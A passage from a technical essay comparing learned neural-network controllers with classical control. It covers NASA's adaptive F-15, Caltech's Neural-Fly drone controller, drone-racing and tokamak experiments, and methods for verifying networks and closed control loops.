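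Robust control requires similar knowledge, but training in simulation can use equations that are strongly non-linear and slow to compute, because the controller doesn't have to solve them while the machine runs. Such training cannot prepare a policy for an effect that the simulation omits and that resembles nothing in the training set. ANYmal, for example, fell when its policies had been trained with the wrong actuator models.

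### NASA's adaptive F-15

Another approach keeps the equations of a classical controller and adjusts a few numbers in flight. NASA began testing a version of this on a modified F-15 fighter in early 2006. The aircraft used dynamic inversion to make its response match a reference model and PID feedback to correct errors. A neural network added further corrections. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without having to identify the damage.

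The network was a weighted sum of its inputs, because the engineers had removed the terms that multiplied inputs together in order to limit the number of weights. For fixed weights it was a linear controller, and changing the weights was equivalent to changing the gains of the control loops or adding links between pitch and roll. Each weight changed in proportion to its input times a *learning signal*, which the computer calculated from the difference between the aircraft's behaviour and the reference model's. The network had not been trained on flight data beforehand.

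In one series of tests the software froze the left *stabilator*, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling or pushing the stick then produced only half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports that adaptation brought no consistent improvement. Pitch control generally felt better, but one pilot rated sideways control at 7 in two of his three tests because of a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft rocking.

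The comparison was difficult because the pilots were adapting too. One pilot rated precise formation flying at 5 on his first flight with the frozen surface and no network, and described a strong tendency to oscillate. When he repeated the test at a later date, again without the network, he gave it a better rating of 3. This left less for the network to improve than the engineers had expected.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rolling oscillation to one weight that fed roll motion into the pitch control. A second weight could have compensated, but a *dead zone*, a standard remedy for drift in adaptive laws, stopped that weight from changing. The designers had set the network to ignore errors smaller than 120% of those they saw when they simulated a healthy aircraft, so that it would not keep adapting to trivial ones. During the oscillation the roll errors stayed below this threshold.

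In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identified a deeper fault in the choice of the network's inputs. One input was the PID controller's output. The computer calculated both this input and the learning signal from the same error, so they usually had the same sign, and their product pushed the weight in one direction. Something similar happens in the Rohrs counterexample, where a gain grows with the square of the error. A delay of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer added errors that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the loop began to oscillate, and the oscillation made the weight grow faster.

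A Lyapunov proof for the original design showed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded, but a bounded error can still oscillate enough to make precise flying impossible. Burken and colleagues removed the troublesome input, made the dead zones smaller, slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and let unused weights decay. With the frozen stabilator, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banked turns fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the new design. The average rating for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one. They warn that a definitive rating would need more data.

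Adaptation was more successful against a loss of pitch stability, which the engineers simulated by changing how the aircraft's *canards*, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to angle of attack. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives measurements for the most severe case flown both with and without adaptation. Without adaptation, the pitch loop would have become unstable if its gain had dropped by 18%; with adaptation, it could lose 44%. However, the network's weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, which raised the gain further and reduced the margin against too high a gain. The network had no measurement of stability margin, so it would have responded only once the aircraft began to oscillate.

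NASA's designers had tuned the dead zones in a simulator that did not exactly match the real aircraft. In slides summarising the programme, Bosworth noted that the F-15 was more stable in flight than its aerodynamic model predicted, so the failures simulated in flight were milder than planned. An error in that direction is harmless in a test programme, but nobody knew which way the model was wrong until the aircraft flew.

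### Neural-Fly and its learned basis functions

The F-15's engineers chose by hand the signals that the adaptive weights would multiply. Neural-Fly, the Caltech drone controller, learns them from flight data instead. O'Connell and colleagues divide the unmodelled force f into two factors:

f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w)

Here x describes the drone's motion and w the wind. The *basis functions* φ depend only on the drone, and the *coefficients* a depend only on the wind.

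A simple drag law shows why such a division is possible. If a vehicle moves at speed v into a headwind w, and drag is proportional to the square of its speed through the air, then

c(v + w)² = c·v² + 2cw·v + cw²·1

The basis functions v², v and 1 are the same in every wind, and only their three coefficients change. A controller given these functions can estimate the coefficients from a short stretch of flight, and nothing in the method rules this out in winds stronger than any it has flown in before. No formula this simple is known for a drone's rotors, so O'Connell and colleagues use a neural network for φ. The network takes velocity, attitude and motor commands as inputs and has four outputs. Each of the three components of the force has its own four coefficients, for a total of 12.

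They collected data in a wind tunnel with 1,296 separately controlled fans. A 2.6 kg drone flew random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s, which gave 12 minutes of data and 36,000 measurements. Training then took five minutes on a desktop computer. Each training step has three parts:

1. The algorithm picks one wind and takes two separate batches of data from it. On the first batch it calculates, by least squares, the coefficients a* that best fit the measured forces with the current φ.
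2. It adjusts φ so that φ(x)a* predicts the forces in the second batch better. The derivatives also pass through the calculation of a*, so training favours functions whose coefficients are easy to estimate from little data.
3. In some steps it also trains a second network, the *discriminator* h, to guess from φ(x) which of the six winds the data came from.

The discriminator prevents a shortcut. A drone leans into the wind, so its pitch angle reveals roughly how strong the wind is. A network could learn one force law for small angles and another for large ones, and so encode the wind in φ instead of in a. Such a network would fit the training data but fail when the drone leaned for another reason, such as acceleration. Training therefore minimises

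Σ ( ‖y − φ(x)a*‖² − α · loss(h(φ(x)), k) )

where y is the measured force, k is the number of the wind and α sets the weight of the second term. The loss is high when the discriminator guesses badly, so φ improves by predicting forces well while giving away as little as possible about the wind. This is *adversarial* training, because the two networks have opposite goals. After training, the coefficients from similar winds lay close together, and they separated different winds more clearly than when O'Connell and colleagues left the adversarial term out.

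In flight the network's weights stay fixed, and only the 12 coefficients change. The control force is

u = (force from the known equations) − Ks − φâ

where s measures how far the drone is from its intended motion and â is the current estimate of the coefficients. The last term cancels the predicted air force and takes the place of the integral term in a conventional controller. The estimate follows

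dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The first term pulls the coefficients slowly towards zero, so that they can't drift without limit. The second corrects them whenever the predicted force differs from the measured one, and the third whenever the drone strays from its path. The matrix P represents how uncertain the current estimates are, and the controller updates it with a rule like a Kalman filter's. If recent flight has provided little information about a coefficient, that coefficient therefore changes quickly when new evidence arrives. The matrix R is larger when force measurements are noisier, so the controller gives them less weight.

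### The stability theorem and its assumptions

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

sup ( C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖) )

where sup means the largest value over time. The term d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce with the learned φ, ε is the noise in the force measurement, and da/dt is how fast the wind changes. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the network, the gains and the drone's mass. The theorem does not require persistent excitation, so the drone need not shake itself to keep learning. The price is the term λ‖a‖, which leaves some error in the bound even in a perfectly steady wind.

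The theorem assumes that the intended path is smooth, with bounded derivatives, and that the drone obeys the equation of motion in the proof. In that equation, the controller's force acts instantly and has no upper limit. The real drone can produce thrust of at most 2.2 times its weight, and it has to tilt before it can push sideways. A standard autopilot controls the tilt with a linear PID attitude controller. Calculation and communication add another 15 to 30 milliseconds of delay. Neural-Fly is thus a learned correction on top of a linear inner loop, and the proof applies to the outer part only to the extent that the inner loop follows its commands quickly.

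The theorem also doesn't give the size of d. Spectral normalisation limits how steeply φ can change, which helps to contain the error near the training data, but an engineer can apply the bound to a particular wind only if they know how well φ fits the forces in that wind.

### Flights beyond the training winds

O'Connell and colleagues tested all the controllers on the same drone with the same attitude loop. The drone flew six laps of a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide, taking 6.28 seconds per lap. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. The first two wind speeds are within the training range and the next two are above it. The last wind varied between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s, whereas all the training winds were steady.

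| Controller | 0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear baseline with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Incremental dynamic inversion (INDI) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with constant basis functions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with another drone's network | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
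| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. The fairest test of the network is a comparison with the version that uses the same adaptive law but has constant basis functions instead of the learned φ. That version estimates the force directly, much as INDI and L1 control do, and its errors are similar to INDI's. Replacing the constants with the network reduced the error by 42% in still air and by 43% in the varying wind, but by only 22% at 12.1 m/s.

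Neural-Fly's lead over INDI also narrowed in stronger wind. Its improvement over INDI averaged 35%, but fell from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 m/s, where its error was 8.7 cm and INDI's was 10.1 cm. That wind was twice as strong as any in the training data. The drone also had to lean further into it, so the inputs to the network were probably outside their training range as well. INDI measures the force instead of predicting it from a learned pattern, so it has no training range.

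The hardware also affects this comparison. The position controllers ran at 50 Hz, which handicaps methods that depend on fast measurement. O'Connell and colleagues cite an INDI controller by Tal and Karaman that ran at 500 Hz with optical sensors on the motors. It flew a much lighter drone at up to 12.9 m/s with a root-mean-square tracking error of 6.6 cm. On a standard drone, prediction partly compensates for the slow control loop. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain on faster hardware.

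The network also transferred between vehicles. The "other drone" in the table was a commercial model that weighed a little over half as much and measured 52 cm across instead of 85 cm. Using its data increased the error by no more than 1.1 cm in any wind. This is weaker evidence for vehicles with another shape, because both drones are quadrotors and the online coefficients can rescale the learned forces to suit a different size.

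These flights support the claim that a network can help in conditions missing from its training data, at least when the network supplies the pattern of the force and an adaptive law supplies the force's current strength. They don't show how far beyond the data the pattern holds. The theorem doesn't limit d at 12.1 m/s, so the only evidence that d was small enough at that speed is that the drone followed the figure-eight closely.

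## When neural controllers outperform classical ones

Neural-Fly followed a figure-eight path more closely than the classical controllers it was compared with, but faster hardware might have closed much of the gap. Other claims that neural networks control better also depend on the measure, the task and the quality of the controller used for comparison.

### What a fair comparison requires

The choice of measure alone can determine which controller scores better. Suppose two drones start 1 metre from their target. Controller A closes 63% of the distance to its resting point every 0.2 seconds, but that point is 5 cm off target. Controller B takes 0.5 seconds to close the same fraction but settles exactly on target. Over the first 5 seconds, A has the smaller root-mean-square error, 16 cm against 22 cm. Over five minutes, B has the smaller error, 3 cm against 5 cm, though neither comparison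 accounts for crashes. An engineer should choose A if the drone must dodge an obstacle and B if it must hold a camera still.

A fair comparison also gives both controllers the same measurements. In a process plant, an extra sensor can matter more than the control law. Suppose liquid spends an average of 20 minutes in a stirred, heated tank, and the only thermometer sits in the outlet pipe, five minutes downstream. If the feed suddenly cools by 10 K, the tank cools by 2.2 K before the thermometer registers any change, and no controller that relies on it can prevent this. A second thermometer in the feed pipe lets the controller raise the heating at once. Either a network or a PID controller that uses both thermometers will therefore beat a PID controller that uses only the first. The PID controller needs just one added line of arithmetic, which multiplies the drop in feed temperature by the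 flow rate and the liquid's heat capacity. The network itself adds an advantage only if the extra heat is hard to calculate, for instance because part of the feed boils.

Researchers comparing neural and classical controllers often give one an unintended advantage. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on drones that follow a path. Four of the earlier papers it lists tested a learned policy against a classical controller. In all four, the researchers optimised the policy for the objective they then measured, but did not do the same for the classical controller. Some used the classical controller from a drone's standard software. Others tuned it for hovering and then tested it on fast curves.

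Here, a learned controller *outperforms* a classical one if it does better than the best classical design for a stated task, on a stated measure. Both controllers must have the same sensors, actuators and update rate. Kunapuli and colleagues also require that both have the same tuning objective, practice data and knowledge of the path ahead.

### Path tracking and ball catching on equal terms

Kunapuli and colleagues then ran such a comparison in simulation, using an ordinary quadrotor and a vehicle with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the path. Each path combined smooth oscillations along three axes, and the vehicle started up to half a metre off it along each axis.

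The classical rival was a *geometric controller*, a non-linear design with two nested loops. The outer loop calculates the acceleration that the drone should have:

a = K_p(p_d − p) + K_v(v_d − v) + a_d + g

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, the subscript d marks their planned values, and g offsets gravity. The inner loop tilts the drone until its thrust points in the required direction. The term a_d is the acceleration of the planned path, known as a *feedforward* term. The most demanding paths require up to 18 m/s² along a single axis. Without feedforward, the drone has to fall behind the planned path before the other terms can supply that acceleration.

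This controller has only eight gains. An optimisation program chose them by testing values in simulation, with the same reward and the same kind of path used to train the policy. The policy, a network with three layers of 256 units, trained for about half an hour on 200 million simulated steps. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path.

For the drone with the arm, Kunapuli and colleagues also measured what happens when one side lacks some of this help:

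| Controller | Position error on curved paths (m) |
|---|---|
| Policy with all the help | 0.118 |
| Policy trained only on hovering | 0.172 |
| Policy without the path ahead | 0.406 |
| Geometric controller with all the help | 0.136 |
| Geometric controller tuned for hovering | 0.153 |
| Geometric controller tuned by hand | 0.167 |
| Geometric controller without feedforward | 0.318 |
| Geometric controller with an integral term in place of feedforward | 0.350 |

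When both controllers had the same knowledge of the path ahead, the network cut the error by 13%. The error falls by two thirds between the first row and the last, but knowledge of the path ahead accounts for far more of that reduction than the type of controller does.

On the ordinary quadrotor the policy had a larger advantage, with an error of 0.119 m against the geometric controller's 0.158 m. As with controllers A and B above, the two errors had different causes. The policy removed the initial offset faster but kept a small error afterwards, whereas the geometric controller's error fell to zero. On the drone with the arm, the classical controller earned a reward of 13.8 out of a possible 15 and the policy 13.6, but on the ordinary quadrotor the policy earned 14.2 and the classical controller 13.4. Kunapuli and colleagues' conclusion that the classical controller did better on the reward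 therefore holds only for the drone with the arm.

Speed of response matters most when the drone has to be somewhere by a deadline. In another simulated test, a ball flew towards the drone with the arm, which had to reach the right spot in time to catch it. Kunapuli and colleagues tried two policies, one that observed the tip of the arm and one that, like the geometric controller, observed only the vehicle's centre of mass:

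| Time available (s) | Policy observing the arm's tip | Policy observing the centre of mass | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The type of controller makes a large difference when only one second is available to catch a ball, and little difference at two seconds. The second policy received the same measurements of the vehicle as the classical controller and still caught more than twice as many balls at the shortest time, so the choice of measurements does not explain the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the geometric controller's fixed structure is the cause.

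A simpler case shows how much a fixed structure can slow a controller. Suppose a vehicle has to move 1 metre and stop, and can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in either direction. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the rest, which takes 0.63 seconds. A linear law with the same limit, tuned to arrive without overshoot, uses full acceleration only at the first instant and takes 1.5 seconds to come within 5 cm. Training can find commands close to the fastest ones, but engineers have also known for decades how to calculate them for simple vehicles, and model predictive control (MPC) can approximate them for complicated ones. The ball-catching result therefore shows only that the neural controller beat one widely used classical controller, and a test against MPC might have been closer.

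### Racing drones and the choice of objective

Drone racing provides that test. A drone has to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible, with its motors close to their limits. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a policy with two forms of MPC on a seven-gate track.

The first, *trajectory tracking*, calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to keep the drone at the planned place at each moment. The second, *contouring control*, follows a path without a fixed timetable. At every update it looks for commands that move the drone far along the path without straying too far from it. The policy had neither a path nor a timetable. At each step k of its training it received the reward

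r_k = |g − p_{k−1}| − |g − p_k| − 0.01|ω_k|

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rotation rate. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate, and the last discourages violent rotation. A collision cost 10 points.

All three designs used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model with some random variation, on a more realistic simulation, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs:

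| Controller | Simple model | Realistic model | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 4.92 s, 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Contouring control | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| Learned policy | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The classical controllers were faster than the policy on the model engineers had designed them for. They lost on the real drone because a time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, leaving none for catching up when the drone falls slightly behind. Engineers can keep some thrust in reserve by planning for less than the motors can give. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with such a limit completed the same track every time, but took 6.12 seconds. A team that could not risk a crash would prefer that controller to the policy, which failed in 15% of its real runs.

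Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the policy won because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. First, they trained a policy to minimise exactly the cost that MPC minimises in trajectory tracking. It tracked the plan less accurately than MPC did, and both failed on the realistic model. Then they used the same learning algorithm to train one policy with a reward for progress towards the gates and another with a reward for tracking, without varying the drone's parameters during training. Only the policy rewarded for progress flew the realistic model successfully.

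"Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing: Optimal Control versus Reinforcement Learning" concludes that learned controllers win because they can be trained on the actual goal of the race. Model predictive control (MPC) needs an objective that a computer can optimise within milliseconds, so engineers replace "fly through the gates quickly" with "stay near this path". When the drone drifts from the path, a tracking controller steers back to it even if a better route to the next gate now exists.

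This explanation suggests giving the classical controller a better objective too. Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) did this on the same track in *MPCC++*. They replaced the pull towards a path with a tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrow at each gate, and the controller can take any route inside it. They also tuned the controller automatically over 600 simulated trials and corrected the drone's model with aerodynamic forces, using a polynomial fitted to flight data rather than a neural network.

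On the real drone, the new controller averaged 5.38 seconds per lap and never crashed. The older contouring controller, tuned by the same procedure, averaged 5.67 seconds and succeeded 59% of the time, so the gain did not come from tuning alone. The learned correction helped clearly in simulation but saved only 0.03 seconds on the real drone, well within the variation between laps. Song and colleagues' policy averaged 5.35 seconds, which is not meaningfully faster, and succeeded 85% of the time. It is harder to tell whether it was less reliable, because Krinner and colleagues averaged over ten runs, and a controller that fails 15% of the time would still complete ten runs in a row about one time in five.

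Krinner and colleagues proved that their controller, once it has a plan inside the tunnel, will always find another, but the proof assumes that the tunnel's walls are strict limits. In flight they let the controller cross the walls at a high penalty, because with strict limits the computer sometimes failed to find a solution in time. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the controller's perfect record, which is evidence from flights, like the policy's. They also acknowledge that the controller took considerable engineering effort. The policy, by contrast, trained in minutes on one workstation.

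*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on cars that drift and race, still describes reinforcement learning as the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of handling, ahead of the best MPC. On this one track, at least, that claim is out of date. Song and colleagues found the right cause, but their explanation favours whichever method lets the engineer express the goal with the least distortion, which need not be a neural network. When the goal is hard to write as a path or a tunnel, that method will often be reinforcement learning.

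### Races against human pilots

Learned controllers first became widely known in this field for beating human pilots. In 2022 a University of Zurich drone called Swift beat champion pilots in races on an indoor track, using only its onboard sensors. The same year, Song and colleagues' policy beat three champions on another track. That policy had less delay than the pilots, and cameras around the arena measured its drone's position almost perfectly.

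In 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won a race against other autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi, on a track the researchers did not control, and then beat three former world champions. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* calls this the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition. According to Techno-Science's *At 100 km/h, an autonomous FPV drone beats human champions*, the drone carried one camera, a motion sensor and a small computer. A small network set the motors' power directly, 500 times a second, without a planned trajectory.

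But at the next event, in January 2026, MinChan Kim, a human champion, beat the fastest autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final, as ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports. With the score at four wins each, the drone hit a gate in the last race and did not recover. A researcher on its team told the Khaleej Times, in an Arabic report on Kim's victory, that Kim could keep flying after a collision and their drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera and turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and the fourth finished.

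These races show that learned controllers can work at very high speed outside a laboratory. They are weak evidence that learned controllers outperform classical ones, because they compare learned controllers with human pilots. Pilots also see and react more slowly, so an autonomous drone can win without having a better control law. The crashes of 2026 may have had more to do with the cameras than with the control commands.

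### Plasma control in tokamaks

A *tokamak* uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas at fusion temperatures, in a ring-shaped chamber. The controller adjusts the voltages of a dozen or more coils to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but makes it unstable, so without control a small vertical movement grows exponentially. If the controller loses control of the plasma, the resulting forces can damage the machine.

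In 2022 Degrave and colleagues controlled plasmas in the Swiss tokamak TCV with a policy trained in simulation. In the follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues acknowledged that this approach had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback, including steady-state error, which the drone policies also had. The team reduced the plasma controller's error by changing the network and its training, and confirmed the improvement on TCV.

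A more direct comparison comes from EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak whose standard controller uses a separate PID loop for each quantity. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with two layers of 32 units to set six voltages from the errors in the plasma's current, radial position and height. Training took 30 to 40 minutes. The PID controller still ran the fast coils that hold the plasma in place vertically, because the policy was too slow for that loop.

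Guo and colleagues compared one discharge under the policy with one under PID. The average error in radial position was 1.6 cm under PID and 0.5 cm under the policy. The average error in plasma current was almost the same, but the largest error was 19 kiloamperes under PID and 32 under the policy, against a target current of 500.

Guo and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on a linearised model of the plasma, so it cannot have outperformed the PID controller by learning non-linear behaviour that the model left out. It did better by coordinating the coils, which separate PID loops do not do. A linear quadratic regulator designed on the same model would also coordinate them, but Guo and colleagues did not test one. The PID controller may also have been poorly tuned. Most of its radial error was a nearly constant offset, which an integral term normally removes.

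The policy had weaknesses that do not show in the error figures. It shifted work away from the coils that mainly control vertical position, and Guo and colleagues warn that this could reduce the vertical stability margin in more demanding plasmas. The reward covered only the three tracking errors, not this margin. The policy also could not fully sustain plasmas in the *divertor* configuration, in which magnetic fields hold the plasma's edge away from the wall. It had trained on plasmas that touch the wall, and the linear model omits the shape changes that matter in the divertor configuration. The machine needed a PID controller and a separate protection system in reserve.

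In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, a second study on the same machine, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a policy with stronger controllers. They tested it against the PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator on the same simulated plant, with the same actuator limits and imperfect measurements. The policy held the plasma's height about as accurately as PID and drove the coils less hard. On the real machine, it took over control in more than ten discharges, with typical errors of 1 to 5 mm, again comparable to PID and with less coil effort. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) reports that a policy for the Chinese tokamak HL-3 also performed on a par with PID during 400 milliseconds of control.

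Even when accuracy is about equal, fusion researchers keep working on learned control, mainly because it may spare them design work. A PID-based system first needs software that reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) instead proposes one network that turns the raw measurements into commands. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with more flexibility than heavily model-based controllers allow.

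The most ambitious recent design covers the start of a discharge, when the plasma grows and detaches from the wall. Classical systems switch from one control law to another at that moment. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for the whole sequence on a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. They tested it on 1,024 combinations of target current, density and shape. The plasma detached in 86% of the runs and was still detached at the end in 58%. The second figure was about 74% for target currents up to 300 kiloamperes and 28% for higher currents. Adishchev and colleagues think many of the failed targets are physically unreachable without extra heating.

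The study did not test a classical controller on the same targets, so we don't know whether 58% is better or worse than an engineer would achieve by retuning PID for each one. But the policy is meant to help engineers plan discharges on a computer, which is a sensible first use for a controller that fails this often, because each failure wastes only one simulation.

### Conditions that favour each kind of controller

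A neural network offers little advantage near a single operating point, where the linear model is accurate. It is more likely to outperform a classical controller when the plant moves quickly through a wide range of states, as in racing or ball catching. A wide range is not enough on its own, however, because gain scheduling and MPC can also cover one.

The forces missing from the model must also be the same whenever the measurements are the same, as the lift near a floor is. If the sensors don't detect a gust, either kind of controller has to correct for it through feedback, and in that case fast sensors and actuators help more than a larger network.

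A neural controller must be trained under the conditions it will be used in, including details such as motor lag. Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated drone whose motors responded instantly and without limit, then tested it on one with realistic motors. The policy scored 2.9 out of 15 and strayed 0.86 metres from its path on average. The geometric controller, tuned on the same simplified drone, scored 12.7 and strayed 0.23 metres. They think the policy had learned to switch its commands between extremes, which real motors cannot follow. When trained with realistic motors, the policy scored 13.1, slightly more than the geometric controller. A policy trained on a simple model can still work on a real drone, as the racing policy did, but an engineer can't count on it.

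The network's many parameters make it vulnerable to an inaccurate simulator, but they also let it benefit from training on varied simulated drones. When the test drones varied in mass, inertia and thrust, policies trained with such variation followed their paths with errors of 0.11 to 0.12 metres. Tuning the geometric controller over a moderate range of drones left its error at 0.16 metres, and tuning it over a wider range raised the error to 0.22 metres. The controller's eight fixed gains cannot suit drones that differ so much. An adaptive classical controller might suit them, but the comparison did not include one.

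Finally, a network trained by reinforcement learning has an advantage when the goal is hard to write as a path. Getting through a set of gates or arriving before a ball does is easy to reward but hard to specify as a position at each moment. A passenger aircraft on final approach, by contrast, has a published path, and the engineer wants the aircraft to stay on it.

Classical control is therefore the better choice when a plant runs mostly in steady operation, when small lasting errors matter, and when the engineer has a good physical model but little data. It is also safer when the plant may enter a condition that nobody simulated. With the realistic motors, the geometric controller lost some accuracy, while the policy trained on the wrong motors was useless. For the many tasks between these cases, a residual model is often the better compromise, because the classical law still works without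 the network.

### Rates of dangerous failure

Average error is rarely the most important measure for a safety-critical machine. A controller that halves the average error but doubles the number of crashes is worse, and most of these comparisons could not detect the extra crashes. The drone-racing studies report success rates because crashes in racing are frequent enough to count. But a success rate of 85%, or of 100% over ten runs, does not come close to establishing the reliability that an aircraft or a reactor needs.

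The error figures also give some hints about rare failures. In Kunapuli and colleagues' test with the ordinary quadrotor, the geometric controller's error varied four times as much between runs as the learned policy's. Its error averaged 0.158 metres with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres, so it must have strayed a long way in a few runs. On this evidence, the learned policy was more consistent, at least on the simulated drone it was trained on. The simplified-motor test suggests instead that the geometric controller was more consistent.

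The fusion studies have the most useful baseline. Of 251 recent discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma, and Xing and colleagues attribute 77% of these to loss of vertical control. By that count, loss of vertical control ended more than one discharge in four. Their policy kept the plasma stable while it was running, but it ran for only part of each discharge, so its results cannot be compared with the rate for whole discharges. To find out whether learned control is safer there, the operators would have to assign discharges at random to the policy or to PID over a full campaign and count the disruptions.

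## Proving that a loop containing a neural network is stable and safe

Counting crashes or disruptions takes many trials, and each failure can destroy a machine. A proof covers every starting state in a stated range without running the machine. As argued earlier, a loop containing a neural network needs other evidence of safety because the usual proof relied on the model. Proofs are still possible for a loop that connects a trained network with fixed weights to a particular set of equations for the plant.

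### Checking a network by itself

*Neural network verification* means proving that a network's outputs stay within set limits for every input in a given range. The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace a large lookup table of its advisories. Each network has five continuous inputs, so testing cannot cover every case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, a program they had written for such proofs. One requirement was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

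A verifier computes bounds that hold for a whole range of inputs, instead of testing inputs one by one. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a number z between −1 and 1. Its output lies between 0 and the straight line (z + 1)/2. The verifier carries such bounds through the layers until it has limits on the network's output. If these limits are too loose to show whether the property being checked holds, it splits the range of inputs into smaller pieces and tries again. This is called *branch and bound*. In the example, splitting at z = 0 makes the bounds exact, because a ReLU follows a straight line on each side of zero. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so for every known method the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

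The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each and are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 problems based on them, with an average time limit of just under two minutes. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*).

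A correct network can still be part of an unsafe loop. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network always applies full braking when an obstacle is within 25 metres. On the wet road of the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s would still hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. To rule this out, the engineer has to verify the closed loop, tracking the plant's motion as well as the network's output.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, based on a relative of ACAS Xu, from the latest yearly competition for neural control systems. Nine small networks advise a pilot once per second. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending, and it must keep a vertical gap of more than 100 feet for ten seconds. If the pilot responds to each advisory with a medium acceleration, the requirement holds for initial descents of 19.5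 and 22.5 feet per second but fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot responds in the least helpful way the benchmark allows, the requirement also fails at 22.5.

However, the failures at the two highest speeds are due to the scenario and don't show that the networks gave bad advice. An aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second needs about 30 feet to level off at the benchmark's strongest climb acceleration, one third of gravity, but it may have only 29 feet, so no advisory could have met the requirement. Checking the networks alone could not have revealed this problem. The aircraft are also still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation is not yet a collision.

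### Lyapunov functions with a network in the loop

For the pendulum, a few lines of algebra showed that the Lyapunov function V always falls. With thousands of weights in the controller, a computer has to do the checking. If the controller updates at fixed steps, the closed loop is

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k))

where f is the plant model and π the network. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

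V(x_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x_k)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. A verifier can treat f, π and V as one long calculation and bound the result as it would bound a network's output. Near the target this is hard, because V and its decrease both approach zero. The verifier therefore needs very small pieces there, or a small tolerance.

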